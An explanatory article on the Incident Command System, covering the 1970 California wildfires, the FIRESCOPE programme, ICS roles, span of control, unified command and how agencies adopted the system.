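# The Incident Command System: how a common structure lets separate agencies respond together, and whether AI emergencies could have one

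## What is the Incident Command System, and what failure was it designed to fix?

The Incident Command System (ICS) is a standard structure of roles, terms and procedures for managing emergencies at the scene. It is meant to let agencies that do not normally work together run one response. One person, the incident commander, sets the objectives and is responsible for the whole response. If the emergency grows large enough, other people take charge of field operations, planning, supplies and money. Seven fire and emergency agencies developed ICS in California in the 1970s for wildfires, and responders now also use it for floods, earthquakes and chemical accidents. Since 2004, the US government has required federal responders to use it, along with states and localities that accept federal money to prepare for emergencies.

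### Agencies, jurisdictions and mutual aid

In emergency response, an agency is an organisation with its own staff, budget and chain of command, such as a city fire department or the US Forest Service. Its jurisdiction is the territory, or the kind of event, for which it is legally responsible. A wildfire in Southern California can cross several jurisdictions in an afternoon, because the region is divided among national forests, land under state protection, and counties and cities with their own fire departments.

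Few agencies can keep enough fire engines for their worst day, so they lend to one another under standing arrangements called mutual aid. Mutual aid has a long history in California. According to *The Unmarked Trail* (2017), the Forest History Society's oral history of the Forest Service, regional leaders made cooperative agreements in 1918 to protect watersheds. A 1923 conference led to another agreement, between three national forests and the city and county of Los Angeles. By 1970 the state also had a Fire Disaster Plan for sending crews and equipment from many communities wherever they were needed.

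Fire departments send engines to help each other under mutual aid agreements. When an engine arrives, someone still has to tell its crew where to go, which radio channel to use and whose orders to follow. If two fires need the same engine, someone has to decide which one gets it.

### The fires of September and October 1970

On 22 September 1970, a man set fire to dry grass in the hills behind Oakland, in northern California, and the fire destroyed 36 homes in less than two hours. Over the next 13 days, hot, dry winds drove 17 major fires across southern California, where almost no rain had fallen for six months. These fires burned half a million acres, destroyed nearly 700 structures and killed 16 people, according to *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980). Richard Chase was a Forest Service researcher who helped run the FIRESCOPE programme, which designed ICS.

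Other counts of the 1970 fires differ. *California Aflame*, a 1971 state report, lists 773 fires, almost 580,000 acres and 722 homes, with costs and damage of $233 million. US Deadly Events' *1970 — Sep 22-Oct 4, CA Wildfires (some arson), esp. Laguna Fire* repeats these figures. Cole (2000), in *The Incident Command System*, gives the same cost and the same 16 deaths but 885 homes, citing a 1987 federal monograph. Some of the gap may come from the areas covered, since Chase wrote about southern California and Cole about fires from Oakland to the Mexican border. Nobody seems to have reconciled the numbers, but the argument over coordination doesn't depend on them.

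The largest of the fires began on 26 September, when an oak tree fell on power lines in the Laguna Mountains east of San Diego. The 100 Fires Project (2023), a series of summaries of notable wildfires, reports that the fire covered less than half an acre at 6.42 in the morning and 40 acres eight minutes later. The local Forest Service district asked for hand crews, the teams that clear fire lines with tools, but they were already at other fires. Strong winds made retardant drops useless and then grounded the aircraft. The fire travelled 30 miles in its first day and eventually burned 175,425 acres and 382 homes. It killed eight people, though some reports say 16, which would make the usual death toll given for the whole period too low. Firefighters contained it only after the wind dropped. By then more than 70 fire departments and agencies had sent people or equipment.

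### What went wrong between the agencies

Chase thought the most apparent failure was the lack of a central source of accurate, current information about the fires. Each agency gathered reports from its own people and passed them up its own chain of command. Cole, an assistant chief in the state forestry department, described these chains as "stovepipes", with information moving up and down inside each agency but hardly at all between agencies. This mattered most when fires crossed agency boundaries. In the Los Angeles Basin, fires burned out of the national forests, through state watershed land and regional parks, and into the city, and the agency receiving a fire was often "flying blind", as Cole put it.

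Engines and crews were scarce, every fire needed more of them, and each agency gathered information and requested help separately, with no shared picture of the fires. Chase wrote that this made it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to set rational priorities. In the best-known illustration, from Cole, engines from the north of the state passed engines from the south on Interstate 5, each heading to a fire hundreds of miles away when it could have gone to one nearer home. *History of ICS*, by the emergency management training firm EMSI, tells the same story. Neither version gives a date, a department or a number of engines, and Cole was writing 30 years later. The story is good evidence of how California's fire services remember 1970, but weaker evidence of how much equipment was misdirected.

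The missing hand crews at Laguna are a slightly different case because they were busy elsewhere. They might have stayed there even if someone had ranked all the fires perfectly, but nobody was in a position to compare the fires.

Units working side by side on a fire line had trouble reaching each other by radio because their agencies used many different frequencies. The agencies also used different "ten-codes", the numerical shorthand in which "10-4" means "understood". The channels that people did share were full. Bill Gabbert, then in his first season on a Forest Service crew, recalled in Wildfire Today that the Cleveland National Forest had a single channel and that on the first night of the Laguna Fire "you could not get a word in edgewise". More common channels would help units reach each other, but they would reduce the crowding only if people also agreed who should talk on which. The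 agencies in FIRESCOPE did not sign an agreement to share frequencies until 1980, according to FIRESCOPE's *A Record of Significant Decisions* (1981).

Chase and Cole both report confusion over terminology, and Cole specifies the names of equipment. Neither describes a particular mix-up from the fires, but the word "tanker" shows how one could happen. The Forest History Society's account includes both tanker trucks, which carry water by road, and air tankers, which drop it. A commander who asks a neighbouring department for two tankers could reasonably expect either.

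It was just as hard to tell what a borrowed firefighter could do. Since the early 1950s or before, the Forest Service had issued a "red card" that listed the jobs its holder could perform on a fire. Dick Montague, interviewed for the oral history, remembered that other agencies had nothing like it. A Forest Service dispatcher could call up a qualified stranger in the middle of the night from a list of card-holders, but there was no equivalent list for captains on loan from city departments.

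The organisation charts did not match either. Many wildland agencies used the Large Fire Organization, which veterans of the Second World War had developed for big forest fires. A Fire Boss was in charge, with a Line Boss to run the firefighting and a Plans Chief to do the planning. The structure could expand to include other agencies, but EMSI judged that it lacked a strong central way to coordinate them. In 1970 several agencies set up separate command posts and camps for the same fire. Even the Forest Service's own arrangements at Laguna were complicated. By noon on the first day there were three zones, each with a Fire Boss, and a general headquarters above them. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)*, a short official introduction, adds that too many people reported to one supervisor. The number of people who report to a supervisor is called the span of control.

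Last, it was unclear who could decide what. Each agency had authority inside its own boundary, but the departments had no agreed rules for making decisions together when a fire crossed two or three boundaries, so they improvised. The Forest Service introduction names unclear or unspecified objectives as probably the worst problem of the period, whereas Chase put the lack of information first. They may differ because someone in a regional office would notice the lack of a map of all the fires, while a crew on the fire line would notice that nobody had said what the day's work was meant to achieve.

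### Willing agencies, missing means

Chase wrote that cooperation between federal, state, county and local fire services "was sound", but that particular problems had hampered its effectiveness. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* also describes the agencies as cooperating "to the best of their ability".

Both judgements come from the fire services, which had a reason to judge themselves kindly. Cole is harsher, describing "total chaos" among the responders and coordination that was "often impossible". But Cole does not blame unwillingness either, and that explanation would be hard to reconcile with the turnout at Laguna, where dozens of departments sent crews away from home in the middle of the worst fire season anyone could remember. They lacked a way to use each other's help once it arrived.

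The diagnosis shaped the remedy. If the agencies had been unwilling, the obvious cure would have been to put them all under one master. Since they were willing, it could be enough to give them common terms, a common organisation and a common source of information, and leave their legal powers alone. (Willingness to send an engine is not willingness to accept somebody else's design, and Chase admits that consensus among the partners "remained an elusive goal".)

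Better coordination would not have slowed the wind, and it is unclear how much of the damage it would have prevented. The one estimate from the design period is modest. Chase reports a preliminary assessment, drawing on a 1974 study by the Stanford Research Institute, which put the potential savings at a little over 15 percent of average yearly fire protection costs and losses combined. That figure is for an average year and covers the whole FIRESCOPE package, including weather stations and infrared mapping from aircraft. It was also a forecast, made before anyone had used the system on a large fire.

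### Commanding at the scene and coordinating across scenes

The failures of 1970 happened at two levels. Some occurred within a single fire, such as the duplicate command posts and the crews who could not talk to each other. Others, like the engines on Interstate 5, were failures to coordinate between fires. A commander at Laguna could decide which ridge to send a bulldozer to, but had no way of knowing whether it would do more good at Malibu, and no right to take one from there.

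FIRESCOPE therefore produced two systems. ICS is for command, which means directing people and equipment at the scene. Its companion, the Multiagency Coordination System, is used away from the scene to set priorities and share scarce resources among several incidents. As Chase describes it, each incident has only one ICS organisation, however many agencies take part, and each agency keeps full command authority within its own jurisdiction unless it expressly agrees otherwise. The coordination system has no operational authority of its own. Its staff work on behalf of the agencies that own the engines, collecting information from every agency, tracking available resources and matching requests to them.

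People used to military command found this hard to believe. Robert Irwin, who managed FIRESCOPE from 1975, told the historians Kimberly Stambler and Joseph Barbera about five Army colonels who visited the coordination centre in 1980, after Vice President Mondale had seen and admired it. They asked who was in charge. Irwin explained that the centre ran on a process and a series of forms, and that no single person had command authority. According to EMSI's retelling, each colonel then took Irwin aside and asked who was really in charge.

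ICS is now by far the better known of the two, but Congress did not ask for it at first. A House subcommittee recommended $900,000 for research on fire command and control, and it wanted the laboratory in Riverside, California, to work on detecting and mapping fires from the air. That would have helped agencies see what the fires were doing, but it would have done little about the other problems. EMSI dates the idea of a new system for the fireground itself to 1972, by which time researchers and fire agencies had begun working on the problem together.

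Early in that work, the designers settled on four requirements, according to the U.S. Forest Service. The system had to be cost effective and suit incidents of any kind and size. It had to be standard enough for people from different agencies and places to fit quickly into one structure. Agencies also had to be able to use it every day, for routine calls as well as disasters. Chase explains that otherwise a crew would have to switch from its system for ordinary fires to another for joint ones just as a fire was getting out of hand.

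### From 1970 to 2004

- 1970: Fires in California overwhelm the state's fire services between 22 September and 4 October.
- 1972: FIRESCOPE begins, and seven federal, state and local agencies become partners in it.
- 1978: The Pacoima Fire, near Los Angeles, becomes the first large incident that responders officially manage with ICS, by EMSI's account.
- 1982: The partner agencies have ICS fully in use, according to FIRESCOPE's *Past, Current and Future Directions* (1988), and a version for wildfire agencies across the country follows the same design.
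- 2003–2004: After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the president orders a National Incident Management System (NIMS) with ICS as its command structure. The Department of Homeland Security adopts it the next year, and compliance becomes a condition of federal preparedness aid.

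## How does the system let responders who have never met work together?

The same rules apply to four responders and to 600. Suppose a grass fire starts beside a road at the edge of a city, and the first engine to arrive carries a captain and three firefighters. On arrival the captain becomes the incident commander, without anyone drawing an organisation chart. She decides what the crew should try to achieve and how, watches for danger, calls for more engines if she needs them, and talks to the householder who has come out to look.

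The captain is already using ICS, because the next higher supervisor keeps responsibility for a function until delegating it. This rule is in the *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which maintains the national doctrine. If the captain appoints nobody to plan, she is the planner. The *Operational System Description* (1981), an early ICS manual for fire agencies across the country, also has the organisation grow from the top down. If one person can manage all the functions at once, the incident needs no further organisation.

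### Command and the four sections

By mid-afternoon the wind has pushed the fire towards houses, and 20 engines from six departments are there or on their way. A chief officer has taken over as incident commander and can no longer do everything alone, so three officers join the commander's staff. The safety officer watches for hazards to responders, and the public information officer deals with the press and the public. The liaison officer is the contact for agencies that are helping but don't share command, such as a power company that has sent someone to shut off a line.

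Four sections, each under a chief, take on the rest of the work:

- Operations directs the crews and vehicles that are fighting the fire. Its chief chooses the tactics, meaning where each resource goes and what it does there.
- Planning collects information about the fire, keeps track of every resource and prepares the incident action plan, the single plan for the next work period.
- Logistics supplies the responders with food, fuel, radios, medical care and somewhere to sleep. Evacuated residents need food and beds too, but FEMA gives that job to Operations.
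- Finance/Administration records hours, handles contracts and claims, and adds up the cost.

The commander can add an intelligence and investigations function when finding the cause is part of dealing with the emergency. FEMA's examples include disease outbreaks, coordinated attacks and cyber incidents. The investigators can work within Planning or Operations, join the commander's staff or form their own section.

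According to FEMA, the commander of a large incident manages the organisation that responds rather than the incident itself. The commander doesn't need to know most of the people involved because he deals with a handful of chiefs and officers, whose jobs have the same names and duties everywhere.

Operations can divide its work by place or by task. A division covers an area, such as the north side of a river, and a group does one job wherever it is needed, such as evacuation. If there are too many divisions and groups for the section chief to supervise directly, branches go in between. Each level has its own title: sections have chiefs, branches have directors, divisions and groups have supervisors, and units have leaders. People use these titles in place of the ranks they hold in their own agencies. A battalion chief from one county can therefore take orders from a division supervisor who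 would normally be junior to him, without either having to compare ranks.

Each person also reports to only one supervisor. A crew's home department may have its own operations centre, which can send supplies or arrange relief, but FEMA does not allow the centre to give directions that interfere with the chain of command at the scene.

### How many people one supervisor can manage

By the second day the fire has drawn 600 firefighters. If, for simplicity, they all work in crews of 20, there are 30 crews. If all 30 crew leaders reported to the operations section chief, the chief would have 30 people calling on the radio. With a span of control of five, the 30 crews need six division supervisors. That is still one too many for the chief to supervise directly, so the supervisors report to two branch directors, with three divisions each, and only the directors report to the chief.

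The limit of five is less strict than this calculation suggests. The *Operational System Description* gave a range of three to seven, with five as a rule of thumb, and made an exception for crew leaders, who normally supervise more. Without that exception, our crews of 20 would break the rule. In FEMA's current training, the *NIMS Management Characteristic* course page calls one supervisor to five subordinates optimal, but only as a guideline, and adds that effective management often requires other ratios. The older range still appears on another FEMA course page, *NIMS Management*, which puts the new wording beside a drawing of one supervisor with three subordinates and another with seven. StatPearls, an online medical reference, also teaches three to seven.

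The choice makes a considerable difference to the shape of the organisation:

| Span of control | Supervisors between the 30 crews and the section chief | Levels between them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 (10, then 4, then 2) | 3 |
| 5 | 8 (6, then 2) | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 |

A narrow span gives each supervisor more time for each crew, but it takes more supervisors, and every extra level is another place where a message can stall or change. Under the older range, the chief could have kept all six divisions. The *Operational System Description* bases the decision on the kind of incident, the task, the hazards and the distances between units. Crews cooling embers in a burnt field need less supervision than crews among burning houses. It also advises supervisors to think ahead during a rapid build-up, when too many people may be reporting to one person before anybody notices. FEMA's remedy is to appoint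 supervisors under that person or move some subordinates elsewhere.

### Words, equipment and people that mean the same everywhere

The crews that met in 1970 used different radio codes and equipment names. The *Operational System Description* told everyone at an incident to speak plain English and send only essential messages. It also divided radio traffic among separate networks. One links the commander with the chiefs and supervisors, others serve the crews in each area, another carries supply requests, and aircraft have their own. The separate networks address the radio crowding that crews met on the Laguna Fire.

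Places have fixed names as well. Each incident has one command post, where the commander and planners work, and one base, which houses the main support. Engines wait for a job in a staging area, ready to leave within three minutes. A driver from 300 miles away who hears "report to staging" knows what kind of place to look for and what will happen there.

ICS also uses common names for equipment. A "tanker" is an aircraft and a truck that carries water is a "water tender", so a commander who asks for two tankers should get two aeroplanes. But one engine may pump far more water than another, so FEMA also has agencies "type" their resources. A resource's kind is what it is, such as an engine or a team, and its type is a number that stands for a minimum capability. Type depends on size, power and capacity for equipment, and on experience and qualifications for people. A dispatcher who has never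 seen the fire can tell from an order for a Type 1 engine which engines are adequate.

Commanders can also order resources in bundles. A strike team is a set number of resources of the same kind and type, such as five Type 1 engines with 20 people, under one leader and on a common radio channel. A task force combines different resources for one job, such as clearing debris from a road. Either way, the supervisor deals with one leader instead of several, which helps keep the span of control manageable and cuts radio traffic.

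Once the resources arrive, Planning has to know where they are. The *Operational System Description* allows three conditions: assigned, available and out of service. Whoever changes a resource's condition normally has to report the change. Chase described tracking resources with coloured cards in racks, and with a computer version for bigger fires. He said people could not update the cards fast enough under a heavy load, when good tracking mattered most.

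Standardising people is harder than standardising engines. The red cards of 1970 covered only the Forest Service. The 1981 manual paired ICS with a common qualifications system for fire agencies. The qualification standards at the time concentrated on fires where wildland meets housing. Today's equivalent is the National Qualification System, which lists minimum criteria for each position. A candidate works through a position task book, where evaluators record each required task as the candidate completes it.

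No national body examines everyone, however. FEMA's *The National Standard for Incident Management Education* says the agency sets minimum training and issues certificates only for courses it delivers. Any "authority having jurisdiction", which can be a state, a police department, a charity or a company, may qualify and certify its own people. FEMA recommends that these authorities follow the national system. So when a planning chief arrives from another state, the commander of our fire relies on the judgement of an organisation he may know nothing about, although the task book makes that judgement easier to check.

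The training duty is still in force. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) sets minimum training for department staff who may work on an incident. In May 2026, a council reviewing FEMA recommended keeping the NIMS standards and building a national catalogue of resources, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). Such a catalogue would need typing to be useful, because a list of "engines" with no stated capabilities would recreate the old problem on a national scale.

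### What a common scheme saves

More than 70 departments and agencies responded to the Laguna Fire. Seventy departments form 2,415 pairs (70 × 69 ÷ 2), and if each pair had to work out its own terms and procedures, every department would have 69 sets to learn. With a common system, each department learns one set. A 71st department could then join by learning that same set, instead of working out terms with each of the other 70.

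The count exaggerates the saving in some ways. Most pairs of departments will never meet, and neighbours who fight fires together every summer have already worked out much of what they need. A department that works with ten others saves at most nine sets of arrangements. ICS also takes longer to learn than one neighbour's habits. It is worth learning for a department with 69 possible partners, even if it takes many times as much effort as a single bilateral arrangement, but it may not be for a department with two. The count also leaves out the work of getting 70 departments to agree on a scheme and getting people to give up habits that worked well enough at home.

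In another respect the number is too low, because more than two departments met at once at Laguna. If department A has agreed on one set of radio terms with B and another with C, those agreements are useless once all three are on the same hillside. Bilateral agreements solve this only if they are all consistent with each other, and then they amount to a common scheme.

All of this depends on people knowing the scheme when they need it, so the designers wanted agencies to use it every day. That is why the captain with three firefighters is an incident commander even at a grass fire, which she could put out without the title. Using the system on small fires makes it a habit before one gets out of control.

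### The plan for the next shift

On the first afternoon, the plan can be a few sentences over the radio. StatPearls reduces an incident action plan to four questions: what the responders want to do, who is responsible for doing it, how they will communicate, and what happens if someone is injured. The *Operational System Description* calls for a written plan once several agencies or jurisdictions are involved, or when the work will continue past a shift change. Our fire now meets all these conditions.

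From then on the organisation works in operational periods, often of 12 or 24 hours, and while one shift works the staff prepare for the next. Emergency managers draw this as a letter P. The stem is the first response, which happens once: notification, assessment and a first briefing. The loop at the top repeats for every period:

1. The commander reviews the situation with the section chiefs and sets or revises the objectives.
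2. At a tactics meeting, the operations chief works out how to meet the objectives and what resources that would take.
3. The staff check the proposal before the planning meeting. Can Logistics get the crews and supplies there in time? Is the safety officer satisfied?
4. At the planning meeting the chiefs settle any remaining conflicts and commit themselves to supporting the plan.
5. Planning assembles the document and the commander approves it.
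6. Supervisors hear the plan at a briefing before their shift, then go out and carry it out. The staff watch the results and start again.

If the first objective is to keep the fire west of a highway, the operations chief might propose a cleared line along a ridge, with eight crews working overnight. The logistics chief may answer that only five can get there before dawn. It is much better to learn this at an afternoon meeting than after the work has begun.

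Standard forms carry the results from one person to the next. The most important ones are these:

| Form | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ICS 201 | The first account of the situation, the actions so far and the resources present |
| ICS 202 | Objectives for the period |
| ICS 203 | The names of the people in each position |
| ICS 204 | The assignment for one division or group |
| ICS 205 | Radio channels |
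| ICS 206 | Medical plan for injured responders |
| ICS 211 | The check-in list of everyone who has arrived |
| ICS 214 | A log of what each unit did |
| ICS 215 | The worksheet for matching tactics to resources |

The paperwork helps newcomers most. A division supervisor who flew in overnight wasn't at the fire yesterday and knows no one there. Her assignment sheet lists her crews, their tasks, and the radio channel to use. The forms also slow the response. Tomorrow's plan is based on what people knew this afternoon, so if the fire changes direction at dusk, the plan can be out of date before the briefing. Supervisors then have to adapt it, and the commander may have to discard it.

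### Handing over command

Command of our fire has already passed from the captain to the chief officer, and it will probably pass again. It may go to someone better qualified, to an agency whose land is now burning, or to a fresh commander because the old one is exhausted. A more senior officer does not take command just by arriving. The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, face to face if possible, on the situation, objectives, resources and dangers, and everyone at the scene learns the time of the change. The ICS 201 form also serves as the agenda for this briefing.

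Who responds depends partly on the size of the incident. FEMA grades incidents from Type 5, which responders can deal with in an hour or two, to Type 1, which takes many operational periods and high-level coordination with officials. For a Type 3 incident, which lasts at least a day, the county might request a Type 3 incident management team, an already assembled commander and staff who train together. FEMA describes the grading as partly objective and partly a matter of judgement, and considers the analysis behind the number more important than the number.

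Before such a team takes charge, the agency administrator, an official with legal responsibility for the area, delegates authority to its commander and sets the overall direction and limits. An incident commander's power over 600 people therefore comes from the administrator and lasts only as long as the incident.

### When several agencies are in charge

On the third morning the fire burns from county land into a national forest. The county still has legal authority on its side of the line, but the Forest Service has it on the other, so the two agencies form a unified command. If the fire had only threatened to cross, the *Operational System Description* would have allowed the county to keep a single commander and take a deputy from the Forest Service.

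FEMA's *Unified Command* sets out a doctrine with no single commander. The members of a unified command run the incident through objectives they approve jointly, and each agency keeps its own authority, responsibility and accountability. The members may choose a spokesperson for briefings, but that person is not in charge of the others. They share one staff, so county and federal agencies, for example, do not run separate logistics sections.

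FEMA's tests for membership in a unified command are legal authority or functional responsibility, a specific charge to manage a major part of the response, and a significant impact on the agency's own area. Sending help is not enough to qualify, and FEMA recommends limiting the number of members. A private company can qualify if it is the party responsible for the incident. In FEMA's example of an oil spill at a pier, the members could be the Coast Guard, the state environmental department, a city representative and the ship's owner.

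This arrangement developed in stages. In May 1980, Chase wrote that when a fire crossed several jurisdictions, each agency would command its own ground through its own incident commander unless the agencies agreed otherwise, with planning coordinated at a joint command post. Under the December 1981 manual, the agencies set objectives and strategy together, but one operations chief directs the work on both sides of the boundary. All the responsible agencies must agree on that person, who normally comes from the agency with the largest part of the incident.

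Agencies that would never give up their legal powers can still agree on the day's objectives and let one person direct the work. Crews don't need to know that more than one boss approved the plan, because their orders come from one supervisor.

The drawback is that no member has a casting vote. If the county wants every engine at the houses and the Forest Service wants half of them on the ridge, the members must settle it themselves or go back to the administrators who appointed them. Either can take hours. Sharing a command post and having to sign one plan encourages the members to agree, but can't guarantee that they will.

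### Getting resources from outside

If a second large fire starts 50 miles away and both commanders want the last ten crews in the region, multiagency coordination bodies decide who gets them. If several fires come under the same authority, that authority may also set up an area command to oversee their commanders. Unlike the coordinating bodies, area command is part of the chain of command.

According to FEMA's *There are three major components of the NIMS framework*, an emergency operations centre supports the commander from a distance with information and resources. Above it, a multiagency coordination group handles policy and scarce resources. Its members are typically agency heads or their deputies, so they can commit what their agencies own. A joint information system keeps public messages consistent, so that the county doesn't tell a resident she can go home while the Forest Service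 tells her she can't.

In our case, the logistics sections order crews, but the operations centres find that there are too few, so the group must decide how to divide them. Its members consider which fire threatens more people and where the ten available crews would make the most difference. They might send seven crews to one fire and three to the other. The operations chief at each fire decides what the crews do on arrival. According to FEMA, the group doesn't need to allocate resources when there is enough for everyone, or set policy when an existing policy is adequate.

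Operations centres do not normally command anything, but FEMA notes that they may run shelters so that the incident commander can concentrate on the scene. In a snow emergency, where there may be no single scene and no incident commander, a centre may direct the snowploughs itself.

### A bureaucracy that can change shape

In *The Incident Command System: High-Reliability Organizing for Complex and Volatile Task Environments*, Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied how one fire department used ICS and found that the system produced organisations that were both flexible and reliable. This was a puzzle because ICS is formally a bureaucracy, with fixed roles, written procedures and a strict hierarchy. Organisation theorists have long expected bureaucracies to be efficient in stable conditions and clumsy in unstable ones, and wildfires are highly unstable. The study was inductive, meaning that Bigley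 and Roberts drew their explanation from the material they collected and did not set out to test a hypothesis. They traced the organisations' flexibility and reliability to three things.

The first is the way people build and alter the structure during the incident. They add positions as the work grows and as people arrive to fill them. Individuals switch roles, so someone who commanded the first engine may later run a division or go back to leading a crew. Decisions can also move to the person who knows most about the problem, while formal ranks stay the same. If a building contains an unfamiliar chemical, a junior firefighter with the right training may in effect decide how to approach it. If the overall plan is failing, the commander can pull everyone back and start again with a new plan and a new arrangement of people. Standard roles make all these changes easier because everyone already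 knows what each position does.

Bigley and Roberts also found that the system allows improvisation within limits. Firefighters may use a tool for something its makers never intended, or depart from a routine that does not fit what they find, but they may not pursue their own aims or endanger other crews. A crew that cuts a hole in a roof on its own initiative may release the heat as intended, or may draw the fire towards colleagues on the floor below. Firefighters call such unauthorised action freelancing, and ICS exists partly to stop it. A crew is improvising rather than freelancing if it is still working towards the commander's objectives and the people it might affect know what it is doing.

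Responders also need a shared picture of the incident, though each person's view of it differs. A crew leader knows one room in detail, a division supervisor knows one side of the building roughly, and the commander has an even coarser view of the whole. People keep these views consistent by reporting to their supervisors, briefing newcomers before they start work, and passing on what they know when they change roles. If the reports stop, improvising quickly becomes dangerous because nobody can tell which departures from the plan are harmless.

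The study is a good account of how a rigid-looking system can adapt, but it is weaker evidence about how strangers work together. The people in it worked for one department and had common training and, presumably, years of shared experience. Some of the flexibility may have come from this shared background and not from ICS. With only one department and no comparison group, the study cannot separate the two or show how often departments with the same manuals do badly.

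### A hierarchy laid over a network

A commander has less power over crews from other agencies than over his own. He can tell a borrowed crew where to go, but he did not hire its members, cannot promote them, and can do little if their department decides to withdraw its engines. *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (Moynihan, 2007) described ICS as a "hierarchical network", in which a central command coordinates several organisations with a shared goal. Each organisation keeps some independence, which the organisation chart does not show.

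Moynihan, then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compared responses to five emergencies: two California wildfires, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the 2001 attack on the Pentagon and Hurricane Katrina. He coded after-action reports, interviews and testimony for conditions that seemed to help or hinder the response. Clarity about who was in charge mattered, as one would expect of a hierarchy, but so did trust and good working relations, which help networks. Responders who trusted each other could assign responsibility and decide faster, and they shifted blame less. Larger and more varied networks were harder to coordinate.

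Five cases can suggest such patterns but not measure them, and after-action reports may find good relationships mainly where the outcome was good. Still, the idea clarifies what ICS can do for people who have never met. It gives them roles, a shared vocabulary and a plan, which is enough to start work, but it doesn't give them reasons to believe each other. A commander who asks a stranger whether a road is safe gets an answer in plain English, but must still decide how much to rely on it. Qualifications can partly substitute for having worked together before, and so can joint exercises, where responders get to know each other.

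The description also helps diagnose problems. A department may ignore an assignment because its chief thinks the unified command has neglected his town. Someone who sees only the hierarchy will want clearer orders, but the chief would refuse those too.

### What has to be in place beforehand

The design assumes that responders share a goal. That is a safe assumption with a fire, since everyone wants it out. Responders who share a goal can still have different priorities. The *Operational System Description* gives the example of an airliner crash in a national forest, where fire, medical and police services all have urgent but different objectives. A unified command can put the rescue before the investigation with everyone's agreement. It is much less useful if one member would gain from the emergency continuing or from hiding its cause.

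ICS also needs people who have learned their roles in advance. Chase wrote that coordination presumes common terms and minimum standards of training in all the agencies. FEMA's training programme has three levels, from basic courses for everybody to advanced ones for people who will lead large incidents. But FEMA lets each local authority decide who takes which course, so two departments that have both adopted ICS can differ a good deal in how well their people know it. Moynihan found that weak capacity in a central organisation could undermine the whole response. An untrained planning chief is harder to notice than a vacant planning section, because the post is filled on the chart and the problem shows only when the first plan is late.

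Plain English helps only if responders can reach each other, so communications have to work as well. Chase considered it essential to have reliable links between the parts of the organisation at the scene, and from the command post to the agencies and the coordination centre. Moynihan points out that a large disaster can cut these links and also make victims of the local responders who would have set up the command.

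Finally, the structure takes time to assemble. A captain can take command in seconds, but it may take a day or more to get four sections working, write a plan and put 30 crews in the right places. Moynihan concluded that ICS struggles when a crisis changes rapidly or does most of its damage very early. If a team had reached the Laguna Fire on its first evening and started work on a plan for the morning, much of the fire's spread would have happened before the plan was ready. Until then, the result would have depended on the first officers to arrive and what they had practised.

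## Was the common structure imposed on the agencies or agreed by them?

Agencies have adopted ICS in two different ways. In southern California, seven agencies began negotiating in 1972 and had ICS fully in use ten years later. After 2003, the federal government made adopting ICS a condition of its preparedness funding, and thousands of police forces, hospitals and county offices that had not helped design it had to decide how to respond.

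### Seven agencies and a federal research budget

The partners in FIRESCOPE were the US Forest Service, California's forestry department and Office of Emergency Services, the Los Angeles City fire department, and the fire departments of Los Angeles, Ventura and Santa Barbara counties. None of them had authority over all the others. Congress paid for the research, and FIRESCOPE put the cost of the design at $5 million between 1972 and 1977. The partners lent experienced people to the committees.

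The agencies agreed to the common structure in stages. In January 1974 a technical team drawn from the agencies accepted the general concept, and that June its members signed a development agreement. The designers had been calling the system the Field Command Operations System but, according to EMSI, changed the name that month to stress the incident rather than the system. A policy meeting in August 1975 accepted the term "strike team". By 1976 the agencies had formally agreed on common terminology and procedures, and they began limited field tests.

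The agencies also had to agree on how to make decisions. FIRESCOPE's record shows a first draft of the "decision process" in September 1975, a third draft that the board of directors rejected in 1977, and an order for a sixth draft in 1979. The team that set priorities for the work started as a six-month trial. In 1977 the board approved the implementation plan "in concept" and kept the right to review it every year.

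It took until 1978 for the agencies to agree on how to share the yearly cost of running the regional coordination centre. The Forest Service would pay 25 percent, because it administered 25 percent of the land, and the state and local partners would pay the rest. The board hoped the state would cover the partners' entire share.

In November 1978 the board members signed a commitment to implement ICS. The Los Angeles City fire department adopted it for every kind of response that year, and according to FIRESCOPE's timeline, the other partners had formally adopted it by 1980.

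After the agencies signed, their staff still had to learn the system. At the Pacoima Fire of 1978, responders gave up ICS after a few days and went back to the old Large Fire Organization. EMSI repeats three reasons from Chuck Mills: people had not been properly trained, agencies had not built ICS into their daily routines, and some were trying to run both systems at once. In 1980 the board decided to send qualified ICS advisers to every potentially critical incident.

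### What the partners left unsettled

The researchers had expected the agencies to help define how well the system should perform, and then to work through their differences to reach a common position. Neither happened as planned, which is why Chase wrote that consensus "remained an elusive goal". The agencies could not agree on the layout of the communication system or on standards for data processing, and nobody knew how much money would be available for either. For some parts of the system, the researchers therefore wrote only performance specifications, which state what equipment must do without giving a design that an agency could order.

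The published design was the researchers' best judgement of what would serve the agencies as a group. Chase warned that it was "not presented as fully endorsed in all of its components by all parties". But all the partners had formally accepted the basic concepts, and by May 1980 they had tested and adopted the common terms, organisation and procedures.

The partners agreed on words, roles and procedures but stalled on radios and computers. This is roughly what one would expect, since a fire chief can easily accept a new word for a water truck, while a shared radio system commits the department's budget for years and may not suit its other work. The designers also aimed to reach consensus while respecting each agency's political, legal and financial constraints, and a design that moved powers from one agency to another would not have met that aim.

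FIRESCOPE later estimated that about 60 percent of the whole system was complete when federal funding ended in 1982. EMSI, citing the Forest Service's final report, puts ICS at nearly 90 percent complete and the Multiagency Coordination System at only 40 percent. The coordination system hardly spread beyond California until NIMS revived it two decades later.

Participation in the agreement was also limited. In 1980 the board declined to admit more agencies, on the grounds that the Office of Emergency Services represented them. Orange County joined in 1984, and representatives of northern California's fire services and of volunteer departments joined from 1986. Within each partner agency, staff were ordered to use ICS, and a captain in Ventura County had no more say in it than a county sheriff would have in NIMS.

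### Spread without a mandate

The National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which federal and state agencies had set up in 1974 to align their fire programmes, studied ICS in 1980 and accepted it for national use in 1981. The Forest Service then set its own deadlines of 1983 for its California region and 1985 for the whole service. FEMA (2004) describes the national version of 1982, the National Interagency Incident Management System, as a collaboration between FIRESCOPE and the wildfire group. The group also added ICS positions to the red card, which gave the system the qualification standards that critics had said it lacked.

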